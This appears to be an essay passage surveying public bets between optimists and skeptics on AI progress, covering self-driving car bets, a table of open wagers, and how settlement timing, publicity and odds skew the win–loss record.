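The clearest losses for optimists are in bets on self-driving cars. In November 2010 the economics writer Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) staked $500 against him. Avent wins if, on her 16th birthday in 2026, someone without a license can get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The car must be generally available, and nobody may help guide it, even remotely.

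She was already born when the men made the bet, so her birthday falls no later than 8 November 2026. No company appears to sell such a trip, so Lee has almost certainly won or will soon.

Lee was less skeptical of the technology than his victory suggests. He thought software might match human drivers in the 2020s, but expected lawsuits and cautious regulators to keep it off the market. A commenter said at the time that the route might decide the bet. People can now sleep in a driverless taxi within several American cities, so Avent would have a much better case if the bet had required a ride across one of them.

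In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) describes a larger set of losses. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. Enough people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. By the deadline he counted only Phoenix as a clear case. A reader listed eight cities where the company Cruise was operating or had announced plans, but others noted that there were waiting lists and that many customers in San Francisco could use the service only at night.

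Christiano had put the chance at 60% in 2016, after 10 to 20 hours of reading. He now thinks 30–40% would have been reasonable on the same evidence, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%. The log score roughly supports this comparison. If the true chance was 30%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.18 points worse on average than a forecast of 30%, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.15 points worse. He later guessed that the tenth city would come a little under three years late.

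The wider score also depends heavily on how his dozen bets are counted. They amount to one result because they all depended on the same few companies. Counting each one separately would change the score from 7–4 for the optimists to about 15–7 for the skeptics, without adding any information about AI.

The main unresolved bet on self-driving cars is between John Carmack, a programmer who helped create the game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow. They agreed in March 2022 that the loser would give $10,000 to the winner's chosen charity. As Atwood explains in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars that meet level 5 of the engineering standard SAE J3016 are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

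Level 5 requires the car to do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies. Today's driverless taxis are level 4, which work only in places and conditions their operators have approved. Phoenix is one of the ten largest cities, so the condition about cities may already be met, but Carmack could still lose in 2030 even if level 4 taxis operate in all ten. That would be an awkward win for Atwood, who says he is betting against the technology because people underestimate how hard it is. The men have not named a judge, though someone might have to decide whether a snowstorm is an emergency. They may adjust the stake for inflation in 2030 if both agree, so the loser can block the adjustment.

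A prediction market on Tesla had a similar result, though it is not counted here because it did not have two named sides. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025, but traders who had bet on a launch by the end of that month lost. According to Fortune (2025), the terms excluded services for invited testers and cars that drive themselves from the factory to their buyers, which Tesla had just demonstrated.

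### Bets that are still open

In the next table, "optimist" again refers only to what AI does, even in bets on catastrophe. The odds for prepaid bets assume a real interest rate of 2%.

| Agreed | Optimist v. skeptic | Proposition | Deadline | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Kurzweil v. Kapor | A computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | 50% |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky v. Caplan | AI ends the world | January 2030 | 35% |
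| 2022 | Carmack v. Atwood | Level 5 driverless cars in major cities | January 2030 | 50% |
| 2023 | Barnett v. Caplan | AI earns an A− or better on five of six exams | January 2029 | 50%, before interest |
| 2023 | Barnett v. Caplan | World output passes 130% of its old peak within a year | End of 2042 | 20% |
| 2024 | Colbourn v. Grilo | AI kills everyone | End of 2027 | 46% |
| 2024 | Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | 91% |
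| 2024 or 2025 | Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | 17% |
| 2025 | Colbourn v. bruce | At most a billion people are alive | January 2028 | Prepaid |
| 2025 | Abramovitch v. Ellen | AI revenues do not crash | End of 2026 | 83% |
| 2025 | Manheim v. Grilo | US unemployment averages over 8% | 2027 | 33% |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project v. Basch | AI becomes a "superhuman coder" | End of 2028 | $100 to the optimists if they win |
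| 2025 | Besiroglu v. Litt | AI writes top-quality number theory papers | 2030 | 25% |
| 2025 | Druggan v. Ludwig | AI produces interesting mathematical research | End of 2030 | 50% |
| 2026 | Colbourn v. Caplan | The world ends | January 2030 | 46% |
| 2026 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | US output per head jumps 15% | End of 2033 | 20% |

The bet with Diego Basch came from an open invitation. On its *About Us* page, the nonprofit AI Futures Project promises $100 to anyone who finds an error in its scenario *AI 2027*, and says it would love to bet with anyone who disagrees with a forecast. Some weeks after publishing the scenario, it reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that many people had made offers and that it had confirmed two bets.

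Basch bet that no AI would become a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028, meaning a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The team's rough median for this was 2028, so its own estimate gave it close to even odds of winning. Taylor records that later in 2025, the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, put a similar milestone in May 2031. If Basch wins, the result would count against the team's April 2025 forecast but fit Lifland's later one.

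An anonymous commenter under deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander describes another bet with the team. The commenter wins unless US real GDP growth averages more than 20% a year over some five-year period ending by 2030. That threshold is about one and a half times the record, which the United States set during the Second World War. Five years of 20% growth would make the economy about two and a half times as large. The skeptic could easily win even during a boom that almost everyone would attribute to AI.

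Tamay Besiroglu, who lost to the optimists in 2023, now sides with them. He bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at 3 to 1 in his own favor, that within five years AI will produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. In a second mathematics bet, Michael Druggan and a user called Ludwig staked $1,000 each on whether Litt will say at the end of 2030 that AI has generated any interesting research. Litt therefore judges the second bet while having money on a related question in the first. His conflict of interest is slight, because he could call a result interesting without thinking it belonged in the *Annals*.

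### Results by kind of criterion

Optimists have won every settled bet since 2022 on a contest or a test of language and image models, but the pattern is less clear in other bets.

No settled bet in the tables is about whether general AI will arrive by a near date. The evidence that such claims fail comes from predictions with no money staked on them and from offers to bet that nobody accepted, such as Victor Taelin's. Taylor scored twelve predictions about 2025 and judged ten of them false or mostly false, nine of those because they expected too much of AI. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress. This evidence therefore overrepresents optimistic predictions that failed, and the settled bets may overrepresent optimistic ones that succeeded.

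Results have differed between physical and economic bets. Skeptics have done well on cars, but optimists won the bet on GPT revenue, and Marcus Abramovitch is almost certain to beat Remmelt Ellen on AI companies' revenues. The bets on national and world output are all open, so they don't yet support either side.

Forecasts made without a betting opponent offer another check. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks that year and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, and it scored the forecasts in August. AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had scored a perfect 42 at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also finished a Pokémon game. Whether it could plan a child's birthday party was still uncertain, and planning a wedding for 100 guests was clearly out of reach.

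The scores fit the pattern in the bets. The writer cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Bets have the same problem because bettors need a proposition that someone can check, and developers can train a system more easily when they can check its answers. Optimists may therefore do better on the questions that make good bets than on the wider questions behind them.

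### Why the settled list favors optimists

Optimists can often win before the deadline, so the record favors them while bets are still open. Suppose ten bets made in 2022 have a deadline of 2030. If AI meets the conditions of five bets by 2026 and never meets the others, optimists lead five to zero in 2026, but the final record is five wins each.

Counting only bets whose deadlines have passed avoids the bias from early settlement. Among the settled bets from 2022, this excludes Nathan Helm-Burger's and leaves three, all of which the optimists won. Early settlement therefore doesn't explain why the optimists won every one, though three bets is a very small sample. Including older bets whose deadlines have passed adds Lee's and Christiano's, and with them the skeptics' wins on cars.

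The record of resolved bets also leaves out offers that nobody accepted. Musk never took up Gary Marcus's 2022 offer, for example. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If the forecasters are right, the optimists missed a large win. The optimists also avoided a large loss when Musk did not accept the later $1 million offer.

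This list includes only bets that someone wrote about, and losers have little reason to publicize their results. Christiano and Barnett both announced their own losses, and because Christiano's account came from him, his opponents are known only as a group. Two people who bet privately on AGI by 2025 may have settled without telling anyone.

Many of the bets also involve the same few people, and Caplan or Greg Colbourn is a party to seven of the 16 open ones. Some people have bet on both sides. Barnett lost as a skeptic and now holds the optimistic side against Caplan. Christiano lost as an optimist on cars and as a skeptic on mathematics, and he thinks he has overestimated and underestimated AI about equally often. So we can't rank individual bettors by counting wins for each side.

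### How odds change the verdict

Suppose a skeptic makes 20 bets that AI will fail at some task, staking $100 each time against $1,000. She needs to be right only 9% of the time. If AI fails at three of the tasks, she has lost 17 bets out of 20, but her total is

3 × $1,000 − 17 × $100 = $1,300

Her opponents won 85% of the bets but lost money, because they needed to win 91% to break even. She had judged the odds better than they had, so counting wins alone would be misleading. Similarly, Gary Marcus got long odds in his bet with Miles Brundage, so losing it would not prove Marcus wrong.

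Ellen's likely loss is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he needed only a 17% chance of winning to break even on average. In Ellen and Abramovitch's announcement, he expects a crash by 2029, three years after the bet ends.

The odds can also make a win more impressive. Yudkowsky won on IMO gold at a break-even probability of 12%, while Helm-Burger needed 75%. Taking the break-even probabilities as the true chances gives a rough test of whether the optimists were merely lucky in 2022. Tomás B. and Helm-Burger bet on the same seven events, and if the first won, the second did too, so their two bets count once. If the three remaining questions were independent, the chance that the optimists would win everything was

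0.12 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 3%

The bets were not independent, because rapid progress in AI models helped with all of them. If one common cause had decided every bet, the chance of these results could have been as high as 12%. Even that is low enough to suggest that skeptics were accepting poor odds in 2022 on tests of language and image models, but it is no reason to expect poor odds on bets about cars.
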